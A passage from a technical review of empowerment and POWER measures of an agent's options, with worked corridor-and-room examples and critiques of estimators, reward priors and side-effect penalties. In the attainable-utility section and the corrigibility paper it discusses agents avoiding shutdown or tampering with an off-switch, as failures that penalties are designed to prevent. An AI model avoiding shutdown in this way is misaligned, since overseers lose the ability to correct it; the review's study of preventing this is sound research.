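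Errors also arise without collisions when P is large. Suppose an action a moves a hand to position sin a, with a sensor error of 0.1. The slope at zero is 1, so with P = 25 the linear method gives 5.64 bits. But the hand can only move between −1 and 1, so the upper bound from the previous section limits its empowerment to 2.55 bits. As P increases, the estimate grows without limit while the bound stays the same. The review says that the linear approximation has to be good over the whole range of actions that P allows, but gives no error bounds.

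### A budget is not a hard limit

A motor usually has a maximum force that it can't exceed, however little force it uses at other times. The review gives the example of a robot arm whose acceleration must lie between −4 and 10 metres per second squared. A mean-square budget allows occasional actions of any size, and it lets the agent make one action larger by making another smaller. Salge and colleagues use a budget because it makes the problem tractable, and they knew of no direct method for hard limits on several actions at once. The bounds by Dytso and colleagues came later.

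For the corridor and the room, the hard limits keep both actions between −1 and 1. The sum of their mean squares is then at most 2, and it is 2/3 if the agent chooses both actions uniformly at random. The table compares empowerment, in bits, under these two budgets with the hard-limit values from the previous section.

| Sensor error σ | State | Hard limits | P = 2 | P = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
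| 0.1 | Corridor | 4.93 to 5.49 | 6.76 | 5.37 |
| 0.1 | Room | 5.75 to 6.09 | 7.82 | 6.25 |
| 2 | Corridor | 0.92 to 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Room | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The ranking is the same under all three limits, but no single budget gives the right values at both noise levels. For the room, P would have to be below 0.6 at σ = 0.1 and close to 2 at σ = 2. With P = 2 and large noise, the agent in the corridor uses its whole budget on x, and its root-mean-square distance from the centre is 5.7 units, beyond the corridor's end at 4. When the noise is very large, the corridor's empowerment is 7.1 times the room's under the budget, compared with 3.6 times under hard limits.

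### Sampling the outcomes

Jung and colleagues avoid linearization. They choose a finite list of action sequences and simulate what each one does, so their method can handle walls and other abrupt changes. They find the best probabilities for the sequences with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeats a simple reweighting:

1. Give each of the n sequences the same probability, 1/n.
2. Draw random outcomes for each sequence from the model of the motion, including noise.
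3. For each outcome s of sequence v, compute log( p(s given v) / p(s) ), where p(s) is the average of p(s given i) over all sequences i, weighted by their current probabilities. Average over the outcomes to get d(v), in nats.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by exp(d(v)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the average of d(v) over the sequences stops changing. That average is the estimated empowerment.

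The quantity d(v) is large when the outcomes of sequence v are easy to tell from those of other sequences. Jung and colleagues give an example with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same result. Choosing uniformly gives only about 0.05 nats of information, because the agent rarely picks the action with the different result. The reweighting divides the probability of the common result by 0.99 and that of the rare result by 0.01, so both equal one half after normalization. One round is enough to reach the correct value for two distinct results, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

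With n sequences, each round takes time proportional to n² times the number of outcomes per sequence, since the algorithm compares every outcome with every sequence. Jung and colleagues drew 200 outcomes per sequence. With 625 sequences, the algorithm would require about 78 million probabilities for a single state.

They tested the method on a pendulum, a simulated bicycle and an acrobot, a two-link robot that hangs from a bar and has a motor only at its middle joint. The controller chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it in nearly the same way as an optimal controller given that goal explicitly, kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions, and brought the acrobot into a handstand. For the acrobot, however, they added an action from a controller designed to balance it near the handstand. The robot still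 had to get close to that position by maximizing empowerment, but its available actions already contained information about the goal.

Random sampling can also rank states incorrectly. The bicycle stayed up when it started vertical and tipping one way at 20 degrees per second, but fell when it started tipping the other way at the same rate, even though the two situations are mirror images. With more samples, the controller balanced the bicycle in both.

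### Ceilings from a finite list of actions

The estimate cannot exceed log n, which is 9.29 bits for the 625 sequences in the earlier example. Jung and colleagues used 125 sequences for the pendulum and the bicycle (6.97 bits) and 243 for the acrobot (7.92 bits). Raising the number of levels from five to nine over four steps would raise the limit from 9.29 to 12.68 bits, but each round would take about 110 times as much computation.

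In the running example, suppose the agent has five evenly spaced levels for each of its two actions, which gives 25 commands and a ceiling of 4.64 bits. With a sensor error of 0.01, neighbouring landing points reached from either A or B are at least 12 standard deviations apart, so A and B both score 4.64 bits. With unrestricted actions, the room would score about one bit more than the other starting point.

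The ceiling can also reverse a ranking. If the corridor is 80 units long instead of 8 and the sensor error is 0.1, its empowerment is at least 8.2 bits, and the room's is at most 6.1. With the 25 commands, however, the corridor scores at most 3.5 bits and the room 4.6. The commands have only five levels along the corridor's length, where the sensor could distinguish many more, and the corridor's height is too small for the sensor to separate the five levels across it. Lengthening the corridor further would not change its score with these commands.

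The noise that Jung and colleagues add lowers the scores below their maximum, but too much noise makes the effects of different actions hard to distinguish. They choose the noise, the horizon and the time step by trial and error for each system. For the pendulum, they use a standard deviation of 0.1 for both the angle in radians and the velocity in radians per second, so measuring time in another unit while keeping 0.1 for the velocity would change how the scores vary across states.

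One of their controllers uses the ceiling directly. When the agent has to learn how its world works, it moves each state's estimated empowerment towards log n in proportion to the model's uncertainty about that state. A state about which the model is completely uncertain scores the full ceiling, so replacing 125 sequences with 625 would raise its score by 2.32 bits. Familiar states would gain less if noise already blurs their outcomes together, and the agent would then explore more.

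### Fitting a Gaussian to the outcomes

*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) replaces the list of action sequences with a Gaussian distribution from which the agent draws its actions. A neural network predicts the mean and variance of the next state for each action. The same network, given the mean and variance of the actions, approximates the overall distribution of next states by another Gaussian. A formula then gives the divergence between the distribution for each action and the overall one, so the method needs no random samples. In a test on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest in the upright position.

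Approximating the overall distribution of outcomes with a Gaussian can inflate the empowerment score. Suppose a ball on a ridge rolls into a valley at −1 or 1, depending on the action, and its final position has an error of 0.1. The agent has one binary choice, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. Replacing the two peaks with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance gives 3.33 bits, because that Gaussian includes positions in the middle that the ball never reaches. A state with two narrow outcomes could therefore score higher than one with four or five real options.

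### Learning the channel matrix

In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) keep the linear method but train a neural network to supply the matrix. The network translates observations and action sequences into lists of numbers, called latent codes, and outputs a matrix for each state. They train the whole network so that the matrix times the action code predicts the code of the final observation. They then compute empowerment from the matrix's singular values by water-filling and use it as the reward for a separate controller. They, too, print the capacity formula without the square.

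This approach balanced a pendulum using only 64-by-64-pixel camera images, with two consecutive frames to show the pendulum's speed. It also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, with a horizon of 64 steps. In another test, a ball had to reach a goal through either a wide tunnel or a shorter, narrow one, and it was more likely to take the wide tunnel when the reward gave more weight to empowerment. Estimated empowerment was lower inside the tunnels and in corners, so a learned matrix can capture the effect of walls that a derivative at zero action would miss.

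With latent codes, P no longer has a physical meaning, because nothing in the training objective fixes the scale of the codes. Doubling every action code and halving the matrix leaves the predictions unchanged, and the decoder that turns codes back into actions can compensate. But halving the matrix also halves its singular values, which has the same effect as dividing P by four. For the corridor and the room, that could reduce P/N from 20 to 5 and rank the corridor above the room.

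Their accuracy test also favours their own method. Their reference landscape for the pendulum comes from the three-step matrix of Salge and colleagues, so the test measures how closely an estimator agrees with the linear approximation. They also treat a peak in empowerment at the unstable upright position as a sign of a good estimate. The inversion shows that whether empowerment peaks there depends on P, so an exact calculation with a strong motor could fail this second check.

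### Guessing the action from the outcome

The main alternatives in that comparison are variational lower bounds. One trains a network to guess the action sequence A from the outcome S. If it assigns probability q(A given S) to the sequence the agent actually used, then

mutual information ≥ average of log( q(A given S) / p(A) )

where p(A) is the probability with which the agent chooses A. The two sides are equal if the network's probabilities are exactly right. Maximizing the right-hand side over both q and p gives an estimate of empowerment that requires neither a linear model nor a formula for the noise.

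Since q cannot exceed 1, the bound cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's choices, which is at most 9.29 bits for 625 sequences. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has the same ceiling. A poorly trained network gives a much lower bound, even when every sequence has its own distinct outcome. For example, if the network's top prediction is right only 90% of the time, and it always gives that prediction a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other sequences, the bound is 7.89 bits. A state can therefore rank lower just because the network was trained on it less often.

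Other versions train a network to predict the outcome from the action sequence. They compare the outcome's likelihood under the sequence the agent used with its average likelihood over K sampled sequences. If the sample includes the sequence the agent used, the average is at least 1/K of the likelihood under that sequence, so the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 512 samples the limit is 9 bits, however many distinct options the agent has and even if its actions are continuous. Approximating the average can also push the estimate above the true value, as the single Gaussian did for the ball on the ridge, so the result is not always a lower bound.

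Zhao and colleagues found that all the estimators they tested gave the right pattern for a ball in a box, with high empowerment in the middle and low empowerment near the walls. For the pendulum, only their own estimator and Karl and co-authors' 2019 variational method came close to the reference landscape. In a separate control test, only their method consistently balanced the pendulum. Its average score also varied less across ten training runs, relative to its size, than those of the other methods. Zhao and colleagues rescaled the landscapes before comparing them, so the comparison tests whether the estimators find the right pattern, but not whether they give the right number of bits.

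### Several agents at once

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the linear method to agents that disturb one another. They linearize the joint motion and split the matrix into blocks, one for the effect of each agent's actions on each agent's sensors. The effects of other agents count as noise:

total noise for agent n = sensor noise + variance due to the other agents' actions

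Each agent whitens this noise and allocates its own budget by water-filling. This changes the noise for the other agents, so the calculation repeats for each agent in turn until the allocations stop changing. The allocations then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can increase its empowerment by changing only its own allocation.

Another agent can therefore reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose the corridor and the room have P/N = 1, and a second agent adds noise along x. When the added variance exceeds about 6.1 times the sensor noise, the room scores higher than the corridor. At 15 times, the corridor has 0.5 bits and the room 0.85, because the agent in the room can switch to the y direction and the agent in the corridor cannot. Since the calculation uses the actions that the second agent's budget allows, a strong neighbour lowers an agent's score even if the neighbour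 stands still.

Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, a much stronger agent usually held itself upright and restrained the weaker one, while agents of similar strength could both reach the top. If one agent instead maximized its partner's empowerment, the partner could stand up with torques that would be too weak without this help.

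They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. When the agents did not maximize empowerment, the flock soon moved in one direction and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

In both simulations, each agent senses only its own angle or heading, so it has a single channel. For one agent with fixed noise, empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + σ²P/N), and the state with the larger σ ranks first at every budget. With several agents, the other agents' budgets affect the noise, so changing them can still reverse the ranking.

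## Choosing a measure over reward functions

POWER requires a probability distribution over reward functions, but no noise model or input budget. For the corridor and the room, POWER is the best reward available in the landing set, averaged over this distribution. On a continuum, the analyst has to decide how similar the rewards at neighbouring points should be. Depending on that decision, POWER can rank landing sets by area, rank them by perimeter, or give every state the same score.

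### Independent rewards for every cell

The simplest reward measure on a grid is the one used in the three-state world, where rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues call it the maximum-entropy distribution. With n reachable cells, the expected best reward is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 for every state as the cells shrink. The table compares this score with the one for exponentially distributed rewards, which have a mean of 1 and no upper limit.

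| Cell size ε | Uniform, A | Uniform, B | Exponential, A | Exponential, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.973 | 3.38 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.9975 | 0.9989 | 6.57 | 7.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.99998 | 0.99999 | 11.17 | 11.98 |

With exponential rewards, the expected maximum of n rewards is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.577. Both scores grow without limit as n increases, but the difference between the room's score and the corridor's approaches ln(9/4) ≈ 0.81. Empowerment on this grid is ln n nats, so POWER is about empowerment plus 0.577. If large rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward above t falls as 1/t², the ratio of the room's score to the corridor's approaches 1.5.

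The room ranks first under all three distributions, but the choice of distribution can change whether a gamble scores higher than a certain outcome. Suppose one action leads to A for certain, and another leads to B with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end with a single cell. At ε = 0.1, the certain action scores higher under uniform rewards (0.998 to 0.949), while the gamble scores higher under exponential rewards (6.74 to 6.57).

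When landing is noisy, scores under uniform rewards approach a different limit. Suppose the agent can only choose a square patch of side 0.5 and lands at a random point within it. The corridor contains 16 such patches and the room 36. A patch is worth the average reward of its cells, which approaches 1/2 as the cells shrink. With 25 cells per patch (ε = 0.1), the best patch is worth 0.60 on average in the corridor and 0.62 in the room. With 2,500 cells per patch, the values are 0.510 and 0.512. Refining the grid therefore removes the difference between the corridor and the room, with or without noise.

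Setting the variance of the rewards to 1/ε², so that rewards get larger as the cells shrink, keeps the patch averages from converging to the same value. The best patch is then worth about 3.5 in the corridor and 4.2 in the room at every fine resolution. As the cells shrink, the rewards approach white noise, which has a random total over any region but no value at a single point. If the agent lands exactly where it aims, the best reward grows without bound, so white noise gives a finite score only when the landing point is spread randomly over a region around the target.

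*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) defines white-noise rewards using the distribution of the training data instead of area. Ollivier argues that points drawn evenly from a large domain may be irrelevant or unrealistic, whereas recorded states are realistic. Under this definition, rewards vary more where the data are sparse, so an agent that can reach rarely visited places gets a higher score. Equal-count bins instead favour well-explored regions.

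### Why there is no uniform measure on functions

A uniform distribution over all reward functions would avoid having to choose a measure, but none exists, for the same reason that temperature profiles have no useful volume. A uniform measure would have to give a set of functions the same size after a shift, where a shift adds one fixed function to every member.

A floor can contain infinitely many separate spots, each smaller than the last. For each spot, there is a reward function that rises smoothly to 1 at the spot's centre and is zero outside the spot. Each of these functions defines a set containing all continuous functions that differ from it by less than 1/3 at every point. The sets do not overlap, because any two of the original functions differ by 1 at the centre of a spot. Each set is a shifted copy of every other, so a translation-invariant measure must give them all the same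 size.

As with the small balls in the space of temperature profiles, a positive size makes the total infinite, even if the functions only take values between −2 and 2. A size of zero makes the total zero, so neither choice gives a probability distribution.

A weaker symmetry condition requires only that the distribution stay the same when every reward function is shifted sideways across an unbounded floor. Many distributions satisfy this condition, and the power scores of the corridor and the room depend on which one is used.

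### One random goal

Suppose the reward is 1 inside a disc of radius r and zero elsewhere, and the disc's centre is equally likely to be anywhere on a 20 by 20 floor around the two landing sets. POWER is then the chance that the landing set touches the disc. This is the earlier calculation of arrival within a tolerance, divided by the area of the floor:

A: (4 + 17r + πr²)/400

B: (9 + 12r + πr²)/400

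As the disc shrinks, the scores approach 0.01 and 0.0225, so POWER becomes the share of the floor that the agent can reach. The distribution of goals is the base measure, so putting more goals in one part of the floor has the same effect as stretching that part. As before, the corridor has the higher score if r is greater than 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a measure over reward functions to discourage damage. The agent receives an auxiliary reward for what it could still earn on an unknown future task, and in the implementation the tasks have different goal states. If some goals are more likely than others, closing off a likely goal reduces the auxiliary reward more than closing off an unlikely one.

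If the goal is a single point, an agent whose landing is noisy has zero probability of hitting it exactly, so a reward of 1 there adds nothing to the agent's expected reward. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, draws a goal state from the data distribution ρ and sets its reward to 1/ρ(goal). In the continuous limit, the goal becomes infinitely small and its reward infinitely large, but a noisy agent's expected reward remains finite.

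This choice removes the data distribution from the POWER of A and B. On a grid with exact landing, a cell visited ten times as often is ten times as likely to be the goal but is worth a tenth as much. Each reachable cell contributes ρ × 1/ρ = 1 to the average, so the score is the number of reachable cells. It also has a continuous limit if the landing error is normal with standard deviation σ in each direction and the data cover the whole floor:

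POWER = 1 + (area + 1.25σ × perimeter)/(2πσ²)

At σ = 0.1, this gives 99 for the corridor and 168 for the room. At σ = 1, it gives 5.0 for the corridor and 4.8 for the room. The corridor overtakes the room at a σ of about 0.8, because a noisy agent has some chance of hitting goals just outside its set of targets, and the corridor has a longer edge.

### Rewards that increase in one direction

Some goals amount to getting as far as possible in a certain direction, such as north or uphill. Let the reward at a point s be u · s, where u is an arrow of length 1 whose direction is equally likely to be any angle θ. In a rectangle of length w and height h centred on the origin, the best point is always a corner, with a reward of

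(w/2)|cos θ| + (h/2)|sin θ|

The averages of |cos θ| and |sin θ| are both 2/π, so POWER is (w + h)/π, the perimeter divided by 2π. Cauchy's perimeter formula extends this result to every convex set in the plane. The score is 17/(2π) = 2.71 for the corridor and 12/(2π) = 1.91 for the room, so the corridor (A) ranks first.

With linear rewards, most of the landing set has no effect on POWER. An agent that can land only on the corridor's four corners has the same POWER as one that can land anywhere in the corridor. If a set has holes or dents, the relevant perimeter is that of its convex hull, so a ring-shaped road and the full disc bounded by its outer edge have equal POWER, although their areas are very different.

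The ranking also depends on the units. If the unit for y becomes a tenth as long and the analyst again draws directions evenly in the new coordinates, the corridor measures 8 by 5 and the room 3 by 30. The scores become 26/(2π) = 4.1 and 66/(2π) = 10.5, so B now ranks first. The agent's options have not changed, but a typical goal now depends ten times as much on y. Converting the old reward functions to the new units, instead of drawing new ones, would preserve the original scores.

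### Smooth random rewards

A random goal and a random direction are both very simple. Many goals produce a landscape with several peaks, where nearby points have similar rewards and distant points have unrelated ones. A Gaussian process is a standard model for such landscapes. It draws a random function whose values at any finite list of points follow a joint normal distribution. Take a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and, for two points a distance d apart, the correlation

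exp( −d²/(2ℓ²) )

The number ℓ is the correlation length. Points much closer together than ℓ have nearly equal rewards, and points several times ℓ apart have almost independent ones.

If ℓ is much longer than the landing sets, the reward is nearly a tilted plane within each set. Its slope along each axis is normal with standard deviation 1/ℓ and average absolute value 0.80/ℓ. The agent goes to the best corner, where the average reward is about 3.4/ℓ for the corridor and 2.4/ℓ for the room, or 0.17 and 0.12 at ℓ = 20. Their ratio is the same as for random directions.

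If ℓ is short, each set contains many nearly independent peaks and valleys. Their number is roughly proportional to area/ℓ², and the agent benefits from having more peaks to choose from. At ℓ = 0.05, a standard approximation for the maximum of a smooth random function gives scores of about 3.6 for the corridor and 3.8 for the room. Under the same approximation, the ranking switches between ℓ = 0.5 and ℓ = 2. As ℓ shrinks further, both scores grow without limit and the gap between them slowly closes.

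The correlation length can also differ between directions. Making it ten times shorter along y has the same effect as making the unit for y ten times smaller, so the room scores higher even when both lengths are long compared with the sets. Knowledge of the task can justify a correlation length in a way that a coordinate system alone cannot. For example, a delivery robot's designer might know that a difference of a centimetre hardly ever matters and that being on a different floor usually does.

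White noise with landing errors gives the same model. If the landing error is normal with standard deviation σ, the expected reward is a smooth function of the agent's aim point, with a correlation length of 1.41σ. Reducing the error therefore shortens the correlation length and eventually gives the room the higher power score.

Dudley's entropy bound, named after the mathematician Richard Dudley, connects these averages to cell counts. Define the distance between two points as the root-mean-square difference between their rewards. Let N(η) be the smallest number of balls of radius η, in this distance, that cover the landing set. Then

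expected best reward ≤ 12 ∫₀^∞ √( ln N(η) ) dη

The covering number N(η) is like a count of cells of size η. A grid count uses one cell size, whereas the bound adds up contributions from all cell sizes. When η is larger than the greatest distance between points in the set, one ball covers the set and the contribution is zero, because ln 1 = 0.

If ℓ is long, the corridor still needs several balls at radii where one ball covers the room, and the corridor's height matters only at very small radii. If ℓ is short, almost all pairs of points are about √2 apart, so covering a set takes many balls at most of the relevant radii, and the number of balls depends mainly on the set's area. The bound explains why the ranking can change with ℓ, but it can be several times larger than the true average, so it cannot be used to rank scores as close as 3.6 and 3.8.

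### Probability and scale

An average over reward functions adds up terms of the form

probability of R × best value of R

Doubling every reward in R has the same effect as doubling R's probability, apart from a common factor from rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a goal at the far end of the corridor has probability 0.6, a goal at the top of the room has probability 0.4, and reaching either is worth 1. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. If the second goal is worth 2 instead, B scores 0.8 and ranks first. Keeping both rewards at 1 and changing the probabilities to 0.43 and 0.57 would produce the same ranking.

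An agent that pursues a single reward function behaves the same way whether its rewards are in cents or dollars, so its optimal behaviour does not reveal the scale. But when an analyst averages over several reward functions, the scale of each one acts as a weight.

Economists found the same ambiguity in their work on preference for flexibility. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, David Kreps (1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. He assumes that a larger menu is never worse, and that if adding certain items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. Under these assumptions, the person values menus as if adding up the utility of the best item under each possible future taste. A menu corresponds to a reachable set, and a taste to a reward function.

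*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to menus of lotteries. It shows that a person's choices among menus can reveal which tastes the person considers possible, but not how likely each one is. Doubling the utilities under one taste and halving its probability leaves the predicted choices unchanged. POWER allows the same exchange between the scale of a reward function and its probability, so a higher score does not show that a state is better for more goals, or for more probable ones.

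Even if every reward function is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores depend on the region over which the range is measured. In the earlier example of linear rewards with random directions, scaling over an 8 by 3 floor that just contains both landing sets gives the corridor a score of 0.86 and the room 0.79. Extending the floor to 80 units along x changes the scores to 0.553 and 0.557. The longer floor compresses rewards that vary mainly along x, which favour the corridor. The ranking therefore depends on places that the agent cannot reach from either state.

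Scale also matters when a measure mixes different kinds of reward functions. Suppose half are linear with a random direction, and the other half reward reaching a tiny goal on the 20 by 20 floor. The corridor leads by 0.80 on the linear rewards, and the room leads by 0.0125 on the goals if reaching one is worth 1. The room leads overall only if reaching a goal is worth more than about 64. With the 1/ρ scaling, the reward for a goal grows without limit as the goal shrinks, so the goals eventually determine the ranking whatever their share of the mixture.

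### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for discouraging side effects that uses a sample of reward functions instead of the full average. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent its ordinary task reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most that the agent could obtain under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximizes

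R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner describes the hope behind the method in his thesis: an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals should also keep its ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has written the correct one down.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, avoiding it lets the agent earn more of almost every auxiliary reward, and a penalty on losses alone would permit this.

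The denominator makes the penalty less sensitive to the scale of the auxiliary rewards, because multiplying all of them by 10 multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally. However, the formula does not scale the functions separately, so multiplying only one by 10 has the same effect as listing it ten times.

Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward can also change the penalty. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 raises every Qᵢ by 250 in a world that never ends. The numerator stays the same, but the denominator at least doubles if the original rewards were between 0 and 1, so the penalty falls by at least half. Turner and colleagues also allow the denominator to be the penalty of some mild action, which removes this effect.

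Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five small gridworlds. For each auxiliary reward function, they drew every state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. In another, it had to leave its off-switch alone. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with AUP achieved the best outcome in all five. The relative reachability penalty failed in two, which they attribute to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They used thirty auxiliary functions by default, but five were enough. They take this as evidence that values are correlated across reward functions, so that preserving the values of a few random functions also preserves those of many others.

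The same reward measure would not work on a fine grid, because the penalty for an action can almost disappear even when the physical damage is the same. Suppose an agent jumps once and stays where it lands, and an action halves the number of cells it can jump to. The expected best reward falls by 0.043 if the number drops from 20 to 10, but by only 0.0005 if it drops from 2,000 to 1,000.

With linear rewards, the penalty depends on the units but not on the grid. If doing nothing leads to the corridor and some action leads to the room, the average absolute change in the best reward is 1.17, which is 43% of what the corridor offers. If the two are swapped, the change is the same size but is 61% of what the room offers. Making the unit for y ten times smaller and drawing new directions changes these figures to 161% and 64%, so leaving the corridor now carries the larger penalty.

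Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent moves through a grid of living and dead cells and can create or destroy them, and the patterns keep changing by themselves. With billions of states, learning the values of independent random rewards would take far too much experience. They therefore replaced the random rewards with a learned one:

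1. The agent explores at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces each observation to a single number. That number is the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of this reward it can obtain from different states.
4. It then trains on the actual task with the AUP penalty.

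The side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent. In four tasks, the AUP agent's score was 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of that of an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty. The AUP agent earned less task reward than the unpenalized agent in only one of the four. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the static tasks, but it usually prevented the agent from earning any reward in the task with randomly appearing cells.

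A single auxiliary function is a very small sample of goals. In the running example, one random direction favours the corridor about 70% of the time and the room otherwise. Turner and colleagues suggest that one function is enough in SafeLife because destroying a pattern lowers the best value of many reward functions. This is plausible, but the results also depend on which function is chosen. They also tried a random projection of the image in place of the autoencoder's output, which cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others.

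They also tried autoencoders that compress each observation to 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Each auxiliary reward was a random linear function of these numbers, with coefficients between 0 and 1. This is a random-direction measure on a learned space, so the size of a change depends on how the autoencoder scales each number.

Because no coefficient is negative, position also affects the score. With two such coefficients, the corridor's average best reward is 2.1 and the room's is 1.5. Moving the corridor two units left lowers its score to 1.1 without changing its shape. In the experiments, more latent numbers usually went with more side effects. Turner and colleagues found that the higher-dimensional rewards were harder to learn, so the increase may come from inaccurate value estimates rather than the reward measure itself.

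*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a related penalty, the average absolute change in the expected value of several auxiliary utilities, each with values between 0 and 1. One of these utilities can measure whether the agent's off-switch remains usable. The proofs require the utilities to be diverse but don't depend on which ones are chosen, although the size of the penalty for a particular action does. For example, if an action changes the only utility on the list, adding nine utilities that it doesn't change divides the penalty by ten.

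### Reward priors in zero-shot reinforcement learning

Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning also need a measure over reward functions, but for a different purpose. Their agent first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function, summarizes it in a short list of numbers, and immediately follows a policy suited to that summary. Its performance is the average return over many test reward functions. If the summary kept all the information about the reward function, the best possible performance would be the average optimal value.

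Since the test rewards are usually unknown during training, some researchers choose a reward measure, also called a prior. Earlier work generated rewards with random neural networks, and Ollivier notes that nobody knows how sensitive performance is to that choice. In his paper on the zero-shot loss, he shows how to train directly on white noise, single random goals, scattered goals with random positive or negative weights, and a smoother measure called the Dirichlet prior. He defines them all to have continuous limits.

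The Dirichlet prior makes a reward function r less likely the larger this quantity is:

average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²

Here s′ is the state that follows s in the training data, and α is a positive constant. The prior favours functions that change little from one step to the next, so closeness between states depends on how the agent moves, not on the states' coordinates.

Even with this smoothing, POWER has no finite limit under exact landing. If s and s′ have the same distribution, the first average is at most four times the average of r(s)², so the prior penalizes rough functions at most 4 + α times as strongly as white noise does. Its rewards therefore still contain a white-noise component with at least 1/(4 + α) of the usual variance, which makes the expected best reward grow without bound as the cells shrink.

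Gaussian priors can also lead to odd behaviour. Ollivier analyses an agent that can jump to any state but can store only one number about each reward function. Under any Gaussian prior, including a smooth one, the agent's best strategy is to compare the rewards of two particular states and go to the better one. He concludes that such priors may not match the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing them with sparse goals, though he acknowledges that it is unclear how well this would solve the problem.

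Successor features are a zero-shot method that approximates each reward function by a weighted sum of basic functions, called features. His paper on this method is more reassuring, because it proves that white noise, single goals and scattered goals all lead to the same best features, although the rewards look very different. The proof assumes finitely many states and a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy. Under that penalty, the agent's gain depends on the squares of the rewards and the products of rewards at different states, and these have the same averages under white noise and single goals.

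The agreement between white noise and single goals does not extend to POWER, where the agent goes straight to the best option. Suppose one state leads to two exits that each make up 1% of the training data, and another leads to three exits that each make up 10%. Under both measures, the mean-square reward at an exit is 1/ρ, which is 100 for the rare exits and 10 for the common ones. But single goals give the state with three exits the higher POWER, 3 compared with 2, while white noise gives it the lower POWER, 2.7 compared with 5.6.

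## Which scores have a limit as the grid is refined

As the cells shrink, POWER under independent uniform rewards converges to 1 for both the corridor and the room, so the difference between them disappears. The number of reachable cells grows without limit for both states, but the ratio of the room's count to the corridor's converges to 9/4. Whether a score converges is therefore a separate question from whether its ranking does. A score can also converge on every grid, but to a limit that depends on the grid.

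Empowerment with a fixed amount of sensor noise has a limit that doesn't depend on the grid. In the earlier example, the choice between two points four standard deviations apart is worth 0.91 bits if the agent reads its sensor exactly. If the analyst sorts the readings into cells eight standard deviations wide, the score is 0.84 bits when a cell boundary falls midway between the points and 0.32 bits when it falls on one of them. With cells much narrower than the noise, the score approaches 0.91 bits wherever the boundaries fall.

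### When cell counts settle on volume

Take a bounded set of volume V in n dimensions, and let N(ε) be the number of cells it overlaps. Together these cells cover the set, so their total volume is at least V. Any excess lies in cells that the set's boundary crosses, and every point of those cells is within one cell diagonal of the boundary. If the boundary itself has zero volume, the volume of this margin shrinks to zero with ε, and

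εⁿ × N(ε) → V

The argument works for any position and orientation of the grid. For the corridor and the room, the limits are 4 and 9, so the ratio of the counts tends to 4/9 and the gap in grid empowerment tends to 1.17 bits.

A side of length w overlaps fewer than w/ε + 2 cells, wherever the grid lines fall. The corridor's cells therefore cover an area of less than (8 + 2ε)(0.5 + 2ε), while the room's cells cover at least 9, so the room has more cells than the corridor on every grid parallel to the axes when ε is below 0.27.

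Above that size there is no such guarantee. At ε = 0.49, a grid that starts at the corner of each set gives the corridor 34 cells and the room 49. But on a shared grid with a vertical line at x = 0.05 and a horizontal line at y = 0.245, the corridor extends slightly into a third row and an eighteenth column, so it has 54 cells while the room still has 49.

### Sets of different dimension

A line 8 units long overlaps about 8/ε cells, and a square of side 0.1 overlaps about 0.01/ε². At ε = 0.01, the line has 800 cells and the square 100. The square overtakes the line at ε = 0.00125, and its lead then doubles with every halving of ε. The box-counting dimension of a set describes this growth:

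dimension = limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε)

The dimension is 1 for the line and 2 for the square, and some irregular sets have dimensions in between. As the grid is refined, a set of higher dimension, however small, eventually has more cells than one of lower dimension. Zhao's rule of ranking reachable sets by dimension first and volume second therefore agrees with ranking them by cell count in the limit.

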